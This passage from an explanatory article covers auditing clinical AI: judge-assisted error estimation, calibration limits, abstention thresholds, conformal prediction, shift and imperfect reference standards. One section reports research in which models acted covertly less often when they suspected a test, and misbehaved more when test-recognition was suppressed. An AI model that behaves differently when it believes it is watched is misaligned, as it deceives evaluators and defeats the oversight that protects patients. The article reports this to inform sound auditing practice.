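If the judge flags too many notes, the first term is too high, and on average the second term is too low by the same amount. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the human-labeled notes are a random sample of the same population.

For example, a judge flags 8% of 10,000 notes. Humans and the judge both label another 400:

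| | Human finds an error | Human finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags an error | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Judge flags none | 4 | 366 | 370 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The humans find errors in 5% of the 400 outputs and the judge finds them in 7.5%, so the correction is −2.5 points. Applying it to the judge's 8% rate on the 10,000 gives an estimate of 5.5%. The human labels alone would give 5%. The combined estimate is higher because the judge flagged a smaller share of the 400 than of the 10,000, which suggests that the 400 happened to contain a slightly lower share of errors.

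This judge agrees with the humans on 95.5% of the notes, but so far it has not reduced the number of human labels needed. The standard error is about 1.09 points with or without it. The humans found only 20 errors and the judge disagrees with them on 18 notes, so the difference between the two labels varies almost as much as the human label does.

The remedy is to rely on the judge only in part, by multiplying its labels by a weight λ:

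estimated error rate = λ × (mean of *f* over the notes with only AI labels) + (mean of *y* − λ*f* over the notes with both labels).

Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.5, which moves the estimate to 5.25% and cuts the standard error to 0.86 percentage points. Reaching that standard error with human labels alone would take about 650 labels.

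Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the first formula is algebraically the same as one that survey statisticians published in 1976, and that the version with λ corresponds to their regression estimator. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same connection, but adds that the newer work also covers quantities other than averages, such as regression coefficients. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives auditors formulas for calculating in advance how many human labels a study needs. These reduce to the classical formulas if the judge is uninformative.

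A judge's errors can also differ between groups, as Mozer discusses. If the judge is harsher on notes from interpreted visits, a correction averaged over all visits will not remove the bias within that group, so the auditor again needs human labels from that group. Most of these methods also assume that the sampling plan ignores the labels already seen, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), though some recent extensions let auditors choose cases as they go.

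Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), however many outputs it labels. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels, and the result applies to random samples in which both are yes-or-no. In the example, ρ² is 0.40, so the limit is about 1.7. They also prove that the limit is never above 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the system it is judging.

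High agreement between the judge and the humans doesn't remove this limit. A judge that passes every note would agree with the humans on 95% of the 400 notes but save no human labels. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the model. A larger saving is possible where checking is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. That may be realistic for comparing a note with a recording, but less so for checking a hard diagnosis.

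### Why calibration takes more labels than accuracy

An error rate is a single average, whereas calibration involves a separate average at every confidence level. The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, the auditor sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

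Measured calibration error ignores the signs of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance errors no longer cancel. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 1,000 answers, all at close to 90% confidence, and an auditor sorts them into ten bins of 100, luck alone will typically move each bin's accuracy by about 3 points. The measured calibration error will then be around 2.4 points, although the true value is zero. The overall accuracy estimated from the same 1,000 labels has a standard error of less than 1 point. Larger bins reduce the noise, but overconfidence at one level can then cancel underconfidence at another.

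Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, works out the best compromise. Let *m* be the number of labelled answers, ε the system's error rate and *L* a limit on how fast the calibration gap can change as confidence changes. With *B* bins, merging different confidence levels causes an error of up to about *L*/*B*, and chance adds about √(ε*B*/*m*). The two are equal when *B* = (*L*²*m*/ε)^(1/3), and the total error is then of the order of

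(*L*ε/*m*)^(1/3).

Wang also proves that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no method can do better in the worst case when the answers come from a random sample. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times when estimating accuracy.

Wang summarises the result as "better models are harder to audit", which is true only when uncertainty is measured relative to the error rate. With 10,000 labels and *L* = 1, the formula gives an uncertainty of 2.5 percentage points for a system with a 16% error rate and 1 point for a system with a 1% error rate. The uncertainty is smaller for the better system, but it is as large as that system's error rate, compared with about a sixth of the error rate for the worse system.

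In the single-author preprint, Wang puts the floor at about 0.028 for MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, using ε = 0.16 and *L* = 1.4. With those values the formula gives (1.4 × 0.16/14,042)^(1/3) = 0.025, which also appears in one of Wang's tables. Neither figure is a hard floor, because the formula leaves out constant factors. Wang's 95% interval for *L* is 1.1 to 3.0, which by itself moves the result between 0.023 and 0.032. The result also concerns the worst case. If the calibration gap follows a simple curve with one or two unknown parameters, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, as it does for accuracy.

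### Detecting miscalibration and measuring it

Detecting that a system is miscalibrated takes far fewer labels than measuring by how much. Wang considers a gap as large as the system's claimed error rate, ε, such as when a system states 99% confidence but is right 98% of the time. Detecting that gap takes on the order of 1/ε labels, or 100 here. The threshold lies near *m*ε = 1, where *m*ε is the number of errors expected in *m* labels at the claimed rate. The reason is much the same as for the rule of three, in that an auditor cannot tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one using a sample with almost no errors. Even at *m*ε = 1, about 37% of samples would contain no errors.

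Measuring the gap to within an amount comparable to ε takes many more labels. Setting (*L*ε/*m*)^(1/3) equal to ε and solving for *m* gives *L*/ε², or 10,000 labels when ε is 1% and *L* is 1. Wang's introduction gives the 1/ε² figure, but the theorem it refers to proves only the order 1/ε. A table in the preprint lists 15 labels for detection and 10,000 for estimation at this error rate. Detection is impossible with fewer than 15 labels, but 15 are not enough, because 86% of samples of that size contain no errors.

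According to Wang, auditors can avoid the cube root in the error by choosing which answers to label. They use half their labels across all confidence levels, to learn where the system is overconfident or underconfident, and the other half on the levels where the direction is clear. Knowing the direction lets them keep the signs of the gaps, so chance errors cancel again. Wang derives an error of the order of √(ε/*m*), which does not depend on *L*. For 10,000 labels, ε = 0.16 and *L* = 2.5, this gives 0.004 instead of 0.034. In a test with 2,000 labels from MMLU, the errors for three models were between 0.008 and 0.009.

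The proof wrongly assumes that the limit *L* prevents the calibration gap from staying near zero over a wide range of confidence levels. *L* only limits how fast the gap can change, so the gap can still stay nearly constant. If a system is nearly calibrated everywhere, the direction of the gap may be unclear at most levels, and the gain may not appear. The MMLU test does not address this case, because all three models were plainly overconfident, with calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.26.

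Calibration is also easier to check if the system states only a few confidence levels. With five levels, the auditor doesn't need to group confidence values into bins and can run an ordinary error-rate audit on each level. With 300 labels at the 90% level, for example, the auditor could estimate accuracy to within about 3.4 percentage points.

Building a calibrated system from scratch is easier than measuring the calibration of someone else's. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), a developer needs around 1/τ² examples to achieve a calibration error of at most τ, and can do so by predicting the average rate for every case. Achieving calibration within each of a large family of groups takes more data, and so does checking it. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves that in the worst case an auditor needs at least on the order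 of √*d*/τ² labels, where *d* measures how complex the family of groups is, even with unlimited computing power.

### Estimates without new labels

Wang also claims that self-evaluation without labels provides "exactly zero information" about calibration, and extends the claim to AI judges. The proof compares two situations in which a system receives the same questions, gives the same answers and states the same confidence, but is perfectly calibrated in one and very badly calibrated in the other. Anyone who sees only the questions, answers and confidence levels has to give the same estimate of calibration in both situations, and that estimate will be far off in at least one of them.

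The argument is valid only because it assumes no link between the evaluator's opinion and the truth. By the same reasoning, an experienced physician who reads a diagnosis without seeing the final test result would learn nothing about whether it is right. Wang's experiments add little support. In most of them, confidence had no statistically significant correlation with the size of the calibration gap, but judging by the p-values, some compared only three or four bins. Confidence did predict which answers were correct.

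Auditors often know something about how a judge's verdicts relate to the actual errors. Suppose earlier tests showed that a judge catches 90% of bad notes and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If the true error rate is *p*, the judge will flag a share 0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) of all notes. If it flags 9.25%, auditors can calculate that *p* is 5% without collecting new human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more careful method that builds a judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate.

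The estimate is accurate only if those rates are. If the judge wrongly flags 7% of good notes at this hospital instead of 5%, the same 9.25% implies an error rate of 2.7%. The 90% and 5% came from earlier human labels, which can go out of date when the software or the patients change.

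## Accepting some outputs unchecked, and when that guarantee lapses

If a system's confidence helps predict which of its outputs are right, a hospital can accept the most confident ones without review and refer the rest to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this *reject option* to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for weighing errors against referrals. For example, if a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as bad as having to do a review, and the reviewer is always right, the hospital should accept an output only if its probability of error is below 1 in 20.

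### Choosing a threshold

The hospital doesn't know each output's probability of error, so it sets a minimum confidence and looks at two numbers. One is the share of outputs it accepts, and the other is the error rate among those it accepts. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) calls these coverage and risk, though "coverage" has another meaning in conformal prediction, described below. Here are invented results for 1,000 diagnoses with known answers:

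| Minimum confidence | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| 60% | 700 | 98 | 14% |
| 80% | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| 95% | 150 | 3 | 2% |

A higher threshold means fewer errors but more outputs for people to check. Comparing two systems fairly therefore requires accepting the same share of outputs from each.

Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, report this trade-off for a language-model system that reads Ugandan clinic notes and suggests drugs for children with epilepsy. Its first choice matched the physician's prescription in 70% of visits in one group of patients and 75% in another. The match rate was 95% when the system handled only the half of cases it was most confident about, and 99% for the most confident quarter. These figures measure agreement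 with the physician, not whether the drugs controlled the seizures.

Letting the model decide when to decline works less well. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, gave language models exam-style medical questions, some with a crucial detail removed and some with an added option to decline. Even highly accurate models often failed to decline when they were uncertain. Removing the detail usually raised their uncertainty much less than adding the option did, which is worrying because only the missing detail is a good reason to be unsure.

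A threshold chosen to meet an outside error target can also let through more errors than expected. A hospital that wants at most 5% errors might choose the 95% threshold in the table, where only 2% of outputs were wrong. But that figure comes from 3 errors in 150 outputs, and picking the best of several thresholds tends to favour one whose observed error rate was low by chance. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, address both problems. Their method fixes a list of K thresholds in advance and computes an upper bound on the error rate at each. It then chooses the threshold that accepts the most outputs while its bound stays within the target. For the chosen threshold to meet the target with probability 1 − δ, each bound has to hold with probability 1 − δ/K.

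For 95% confidence across all four thresholds, each bound needs 98.75% confidence. The bound for the 95% threshold is then 6.3%, so no threshold in the table meets the 5% target, and the hospital has to refer everything or label more cases. If it can tolerate 10% errors, the 80% threshold qualifies with a bound of 9.2%, and the hospital can accept 40% of the outputs. The pseudocode in Dong and Shinnou's paper searches every observed score without dividing δ by the number of thresholds, which does not match their theorem. Anyone using the method should follow the theorem.

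### Returning a set of answers

*Conformal prediction* takes a different approach to uncertainty. Instead of accepting or rejecting one answer, it returns a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. (A related method, conformal selection, chooses which hypotheses to pursue.) The simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, has three steps:

1. Take *n* cases with known answers that played no part in training the system. Score each case by how badly the system did on the true answer, for example 1 minus the probability it gave to that answer.
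2. Choose a tolerable error rate α. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. For a new patient, score every possible answer in the same way and return all those that score at or below the threshold.

With *n* = 99 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.80. The system then returns every diagnosis it gives a probability of at least 20%. A patient with probabilities of 55% for appendicitis, 25% for a kidney stone and less than 20% for everything else gets a set of two diagnoses. A patient with 93% for appendicitis gets a set of one. If no diagnosis reaches 20%, the set is empty, and the hospital should refer the patient.

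*Coverage* is the share of patients whose set contains the true answer. It is at least 90% if the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new patient's score for the true answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when combined with the 99 earlier scores (ignoring ties, which can only raise coverage). The set contains the true answer if the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99 earlier scores, which happens exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of all 100. The probability of this is 90/100. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) gives the same proof for any *n*.

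The proof holds even if the system is inaccurate. A procedure could ignore the patients' data, return every possible answer for a random 90% of patients and nothing for the rest, and still have 90% coverage. One of the methods in *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, a study of software that grades narrowing of the spinal canal, achieved 100% coverage by returning all four grades every time. A coverage figure therefore means little without the size of the sets.

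The sets can be useful when there are many possible answers. Eye2Gene is a neural-network system that examines retinal scans and predicts which of 63 genes is causing an inherited eye disease. In *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene*, Pontikos, Woof and colleagues (2025) set a 90% target and measured coverage of 90.5%, with an average of 8.1 genes in a set. Cutting 63 candidates to about eight could help a specialist interpret a genetic test. But every patient in the study had a confirmed cause among those 63 genes. Researchers have linked more than 270 genes to these diseases, and the sets cannot include a cause outside the 63.

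Conformal prediction is less helpful when a question has only two answers and the system is poor at telling them apart. Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, 2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to predict from first-day intensive care notes whether patients with acute kidney failure would die in hospital. The prediction sets included the true outcome 90.4% of the time, but 67.1% of them contained both "death" and "survival", so they were certain to be right but gave the doctor no information.

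If a hospital accepts only the predictions whose set contains one answer and refers the others, the 90% guarantee does not apply to the accepted predictions. None of the sets in this study were empty, so every miss came from the 32.9% of sets with a single answer. The misses were 9.6% of all patients, so about 29% of the single-answer sets were wrong (9.6/32.9). To limit errors among accepted outputs, the hospital needs a rule that targets that error rate directly, such as Dong and Shinnou's.

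### Coverage for groups and individuals

The guarantee is an average over patients, so high coverage in one group can hide low coverage in another. Suppose that coverage is 95% in a group that makes up nine-tenths of patients and 45% in the remaining tenth. Overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5% + 4.5% = 90%.

For a patient in the smaller group, the set is more likely to omit the true diagnosis than to include it. Differences in real data can also be large. In the GPT-4o study, coverage was 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for those who survived. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports 90.0% coverage overall in an experiment on chest images, but 84.2% for one class and 92.0% for the other.

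If the hospital can name the groups in advance, it can calibrate each one separately, which is called *Mondrian* calibration. The rank argument then applies within each group if past and future cases in that group are exchangeable. With α = 0.1 and fewer than nine labelled cases in a group, however, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the method has to return every answer.

A patient might reasonably want 90% coverage for herself rather than for her group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions, a result they credit to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. In their example, a doctor predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. If the recorded data include continuous measurements, practically none of the labelled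 cases will match a new patient exactly. People exactly like her might respond quite differently from people almost like her, and no finite amount of data can rule this out. A method that guarantees coverage for her whatever the truth is must allow for any response, so its intervals have infinite average length. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, similar reasoning forces the method to include each answer at least 90% of the time, so at least 80% of its sets contain both.

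Doctors get around this by assuming that similar patients have similar risks. This extra assumption is usually sensible, but the conformal guarantee does not support it.

Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of patients, however someone defines the group. A method with 99% coverage overall meets this guarantee because its sets miss the true answer for 1% of all patients. Even if those patients all belong to one group containing 10% of patients, coverage in that group is still 90%. But sets with 99% coverage are usually much larger than sets with 90% coverage, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method that meets the guarantee can do substantially better.

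The 90% is also an average over the sets of labelled cases a hospital might draw for calibration. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, point out that a hospital usually calibrates a system once and then uses it on many patients, so an unlucky draw affects all of them. They repeatedly calibrated a classifier of colon tissue images with ten labelled cases each time, and coverage was below 85% in 19% of the calibrations. This is close to the 19.7% that theory predicts. With ten cases, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, so coverage falls below 85% when all ten cases come from the lowest-scoring 85%, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰.

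More labelled cases reduce the risk. With 99 cases, the chance of coverage below 85% is about 6%, and in the experiment by Kladny and colleagues the problem disappeared with 200 cases. Dong and Shinnou's rule avoids the problem because their 1 − δ is the probability of drawing labelled cases that lead to either a safe threshold or no threshold.

### When new cases stop resembling old ones

Even a large calibration sample guarantees nothing about patients who differ from those in it. The GPT-4o study contains an example. In the original admissions 19.3% of patients died, but the researchers dropped many of the survivors so that the two outcomes were equally common. Suppose that coverage for each outcome would be the same in the original admissions. Overall coverage would then be

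0.193 × 99.7% + 0.807 × 81.1% = 84.7%,

which is below the 90% target. The single-answer sets suffer more. In the balanced test set, a set containing only "death" was right about 71% of the time. Among 1,000 of the original admissions, about 88 patients who died and 153 who survived would get that set, so it would be right only 37% of the time. Neither the model nor the threshold has changed in this calculation, only the base rate.

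Changes in equipment, treatment or record-keeping can have similar effects. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied four standard types of machine-learning model on data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, and described how the models' quality declined over time after training. Those models were much simpler than today's language models, but any threshold set on old data can have the same problem.

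*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) calibrated predictions of death at some hospitals and tested them at others, using 106,488 intensive care records from 82 hospitals. It compared patients whose records included a particular measurement with patients whose records lacked it. With one threshold for all patients and a target of 90%, coverage in the worse of the two groups was off by 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points on average, depending on the prediction model. In a similar test between care units of a single hospital, it was off by 5.8 to 8.3 points.

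Calibrating the two groups separately reduced these gaps to 1.7 to 2.6 points between hospitals and 2.9 to 5.2 points between care units. Gaps remained because separate calibration corrects for differences between the groups but not for changes within a group from one site to the next. Some of the improvement also came from pooling results across hospitals. If coverage is 96% at one hospital and 84% at another of the same size, the pooled figure is exactly the 90% target. When You and colleagues evaluated each hospital separately, the improvement shrank for all three prediction models, and for one, separate calibration did slightly worse than a single threshold. A hospital that buys such a system should therefore ask for results from individual sites, and preferably calibrate it on its own patients.

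The guarantee also lapses when the model is updated, just as it does when the patients change. Dong and Shinnou's guarantee assumes a fixed model, and You and colleagues note that a new predictor needs fresh calibration. This is true even if the new version is better. Suppose a system's top diagnosis is right 70% of the time, and the system reaches 90% coverage by returning every diagnosis to which it assigns a probability of at least 20%. An update raises its accuracy to 75% but also makes it overconfident, so it puts nearly all the probability on its top diagnosis. With the old threshold, every set now contains one diagnosis, and coverage drops to 75%. Hospitals that use a model over the internet may not know when the developer has changed it.

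Using a system can also change the data that people later use to check it. Suppose it correctly estimates that each of 100 patients has a 60% risk of dying, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. About 30 of the patients die, so the estimates look far too high. Recalibrating on these outcomes would lower the system's estimates, and doctors might then stop giving the treatment to patients who need it.

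If some outputs are accepted unchecked and people review only those the system refers to them, all the new labels come from cases where the system was unsure, so nobody learns how often the accepted outputs are wrong. If a hospital records accepted diagnoses as established facts, a later audit may count the system's own mistakes as correct answers.

### Systems that recognise a test

Exchangeability also fails if a system can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves differently in each. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published research on training models not to act covertly, for example by withholding relevant information from users. The training made covert actions much rarer in tests. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found that believing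 this made the models act covertly less often. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same month, describes a related experiment in which researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often.

Both studies looked for deception and similar misconduct. They do not show that a model diagnoses patients more carefully when it recognises a test, and a model that is already trying its best could not do better on one. But the possibility is hard to exclude, because a model could easily tell a tidy exam question from a real patient's notes. Adding more recognisable test cases would not help. If 3,000 of them produce no errors, the usual random-sample bound limits the error rate to 0.1% on cases of that kind, but not on cases that the system takes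 to be real.

### Auditing live cases

Auditors can avoid most of these problems by sampling real outputs, including accepted ones, at regular intervals. It is best to draw the sample after the system has produced its answers, so that it cannot treat the checked cases differently. A random sample of this month's outputs also reflects the current patients, equipment and model version, so the hospital can use the labels to set a new threshold.

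These audits detect a change only after it has happened. Suppose a hospital accepts 5,000 outputs a week and 2% are wrong. Reviewers check a random 50 of them and raise an alarm if they find four or more errors. At a 2% error rate, they will raise a false alarm about once a year. If the error rate jumps to 6%, each weekly check has a 35% chance of raising the alarm, so the hospital will wait almost three weeks for it on average. By then it will have accepted about 14,000 outputs, some 850 of them wrong. Checking more outputs shortens the delay, but selective acceptance then saves less labour.

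Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose tying a system's authority to its record. The system would start by flagging possible problems, then make recommendations that people review, and take limited actions on its own only after convincing evidence of safe and stable behaviour. This is a sensible way to use audit results, but the hospital also needs a rule for reducing a system's authority. For example, a model update should normally return the system to a stage where people review its outputs.

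Auditors in a live audit still see outcomes that treatment has changed. In the example of the 100 patients, they would see 30 deaths where the system predicted 60. To check whether the warnings were accurate, they would need to know what happens to similar patients whose doctors did not see the warnings, but withholding a useful warning may be unethical.

Random samples also tend to miss rare failures. An error that affects one output in 10,000 has a 0.5% chance of appearing in a weekly sample of 50, and about a 23% chance of appearing in a year of such samples. Sampling unusual cases more heavily helps if the auditors can guess which kinds of case are dangerous.

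The hardest limit on auditing diagnoses is the time it takes to learn the right answer. If doctors need six months to confirm a diagnosis and the developer updates the model every three months, each completed audit describes a version that the hospital no longer uses.

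## Diagnoses with no certain answer to compare them with

Even after six months, doctors may not know for certain what was wrong with a patient. Other predictions are easier to check. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a surgical risk calculator, built from the records of 1,414,006 American patients, that predicts deaths and complications. Hospitals record who died, so anyone with the records can check its predictions of death. There was no recorded answer for a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, so its developers used the majority opinion of at least seven ophthalmologists.

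Diagnoses usually get their reference standard in one of four ways, and each can be wrong.

| Reference standard | How it settles the diagnosis | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | A pathologist examines a tissue sample | Disease outside the sample, or cells that the pathologist misreads |
| Follow-up | Doctors wait to see what develops | Slow disease that appears after the study ends, or disease that treatment cured |
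| Expert panel | Several specialists vote or reach a consensus | Anything absent from the file, and mistakes that the specialists share |
| Chart review | A reviewer reads the patient's records | Symptoms nobody wrote down, and guesses that later notes repeat as facts |

Studies often mix these, as the test of Dr. CaBot on referral letters did.

### Biopsies for some patients only

A biopsy is painful and sometimes dangerous, so doctors rarely take one from a patient who seems healthy. If the AI system's answer influences who gets a biopsy, the system's measured accuracy can differ greatly from its true accuracy, a problem called *verification bias*.

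Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The system flags 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors biopsy everyone flagged and a random 10% of the rest.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, biopsy | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged, biopsy | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Not flagged, no biopsy | 18 | 729 | 747 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

An auditor who uses only the patients with a biopsy sees 82 ill people, 80 of them flagged, and calculates a sensitivity of 98%. The true figure is 80%, but the auditor doesn't count 18 of the 20 missed cases because those patients never had a biopsy. The auditor also calculates a specificity of 81/171, or 47%, when the true figure is 90%, because the data include all the false alarms but only a tenth of the healthy people whom the system correctly did not flag.

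The biostatistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes published the usual correction in 1983. Doctors chose patients for biopsy based only on whether they were flagged, so the share of biopsied patients who are ill in each group is, on average, right for the whole group: 80/170 for flagged patients and 2/83 for the others. Applying those shares to all 170 flagged and 830 unflagged patients gives 80 and 20 ill people, so the sensitivity is 80/100. The same method gives a specificity of 810/900. In this example, the correction is the same as inverse weighting, in which each unflagged patient with a biopsy counts as ten.

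The corrected sensitivity depends on just two missed cases in the random 10%. If there had been four, the estimate would have been 80/120, or 67%. If there had been one, it would have been 89%.

The method also assumes that, among patients with the same AI result, ill and healthy people are equally likely to get a biopsy. Suppose doctors biopsy the 83 unflagged patients who look most unwell, and 10 of them turn out to be ill. Weighting each case by ten gives 100 missed cases and a sensitivity of 44%. The uncorrected figure is 80/90, or 89%, which is closer to the truth. The auditor can apply the correction separately to patients with each set of symptoms if doctors chose patients by recorded symptoms, but not if they relied on an impression that nobody wrote down.

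Some studies biopsy the patients the system flags and follow up the rest. Every patient then has a diagnosis to compare with the system's, but the two methods are not equally accurate. If follow-up finds only 10 of the 20 missed cases, the system's sensitivity will appear to be 89%, and the other 10 patients will count as correctly cleared.

### Errors in the standard

Even if every patient gets the same reference test, the test can be wrong. Suppose it gives the wrong yes-or-no answer for 100 of 1,000 patients. A flawless AI system will disagree with it on those 100 and appear to be 90% accurate. A system that makes the same 100 mistakes as the test will appear perfect. A system that makes 100 mistakes on other patients will score 80%. The last two systems are equally accurate, but their scores differ by 20 points.

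Errors in the standard distort sensitivity even more when a disease is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the standard correctly identifies all 20 but also labels 49 of the 980 healthy patients (5%) as ill. A flawless system flags only the 20 who are ill, but an auditor using this standard counts 69 patients as ill and calculates the system's sensitivity as 29%.

If auditors know how often the standard errs, they can at least correct the number of cases. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978:

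true share ill = (share the standard calls ill + its specificity − 1) / (its sensitivity + its specificity − 1).

In this example, the formula gives (0.069 + 0.95 − 1)/(1 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, which is correct. The auditor cannot use it to identify which 20 of the 69 patients are ill. When disease is rare, a small error in the standard's assumed specificity also changes the estimate greatly. If the auditor assumed a specificity of 94% instead of 95%, the estimate would halve to about 1%, and at 93% it would be negative.

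To correct the AI system's measured *accuracy*, an auditor can apply the same formula separately to the patients it flagged and to those it didn't. For the flawless system, this gives 20 ill people among the 20 flagged and none among the 980 others, so its estimated sensitivity returns to 100%. But this step also assumes *conditional independence*, which means that the system's errors are unrelated to the standard's, both among people who are truly ill and among people who are truly healthy.

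A worse system might flag 10 of the 20 ill patients and 5 healthy ones, all 5 of whom the standard also labels as ill. The formula treats all 15 flagged patients as ill, so it gives a corrected sensitivity of 15/20, or 75%, which looks plausible even though the true sensitivity is 50%.

Shared errors are likely, because the system and the experts often see the same blurred scan or incomplete notes. A model trained on doctors' labels may also learn their habits. The risk is greater when AI systems help to set the standard. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether doctors had followed a protocol. Several AI models produced the reference answers, which the researchers calibrated against clinicians' blinded reviews of a subset of cases. This makes a large test practical, but if the tested models and the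 reference models misread a record in the same way, and the calibration misses the error, the scores will be too high.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how accurate tests are without a trusted standard. If three imperfect yes-or-no tests make independent errors, there are seven unknowns: the share of people who are ill, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The three results can form eight patterns, and since the shares of patients with each pattern must add up to 1, seven of those shares are free to vary. These seven shares are enough to estimate the seven unknowns, but they leave no extra information for testing whether the errors really are independent.

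### Expert disagreement

When experts provide the standard, auditors can at least measure how often the experts disagree. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested an AI system on the records of patients with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The expert annotators gave matching answers on 326 (65%) of the 500 items in its main set. But about three-quarters of the disagreements that went to adjudication were between equivalent answers or had no clinical importance, and 8.4% were clinically significant.

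Researchers often report agreement as *kappa* (κ), which allows for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On 40 of the simplest questions in a second set of records, the annotators agreed 75% of the time, but κ was only 0.34. Nearly three-quarters of the answers were "False", so two people who answered "False" that often without reading anything would agree about 60% of the time. On the hardest questions in the main set, they agreed only 61% of the time, but κ was 0.57 because few of those matches could have been due to chance. A reader needs both numbers, along with how common each answer was.

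The researchers excluded 11 of the second set's 100 items after adjudication. That may be reasonable for questions with no right answer, but doctors will still face such questions. If a system got 80 of the remaining 89 right, it would score about 90%, but that score wouldn't measure how well it handles questions like the 11 excluded.

An AI system's measured accuracy can depend on which expert judges its output. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations, led by Vincent Misrai, in which an AI system flagged possible problems in the transcripts. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful. If, for example, one urologist accepts 60 of 100 flags and another accepts 30, the positive predictive value is 60% or 30%, depending on whose judgment the auditors use.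 A majority vote would produce a single figure without resolving the disagreement.

Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest treating disagreements differently according to their cause. If two clinicians disagree about whether a note preserved an instruction to seek emergency care, one of them is wrong and a third can settle it. But good clinicians can differ on whether a note is complete enough. For such questions, Abou Mrad and colleagues would report whether the AI system falls within the range of clinicians' opinions. They also recommend reviewing a random sample of cases on which everyone agreed, since everyone may have made the same mistake.

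If no one's opinion deserves to be the standard, the researchers should say so. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, Çetin and Danış (2026) had three physicians apply one checklist to 117 patients to measure how much an audit's result depends on who carries it out. They compared the others with a senior physician, but described the senior physician's ratings as a clinical judgment, not a criterion standard. In such a study, the share of the senior physician's positive answers that another rater matches is usually called *positive percent agreement*. "Sensitivity" is the wrong word because it implies that the senior physician was right.

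Reviewers also need to be able to answer that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Four of the five researchers behind the urology audit make this point in a later policy paper, *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026). They argue that a doctor's silence should not count as a breach of the guidelines, because a transcript shows only the reasoning spoken aloud. They would also judge each consultation by the guidelines in force on its date.

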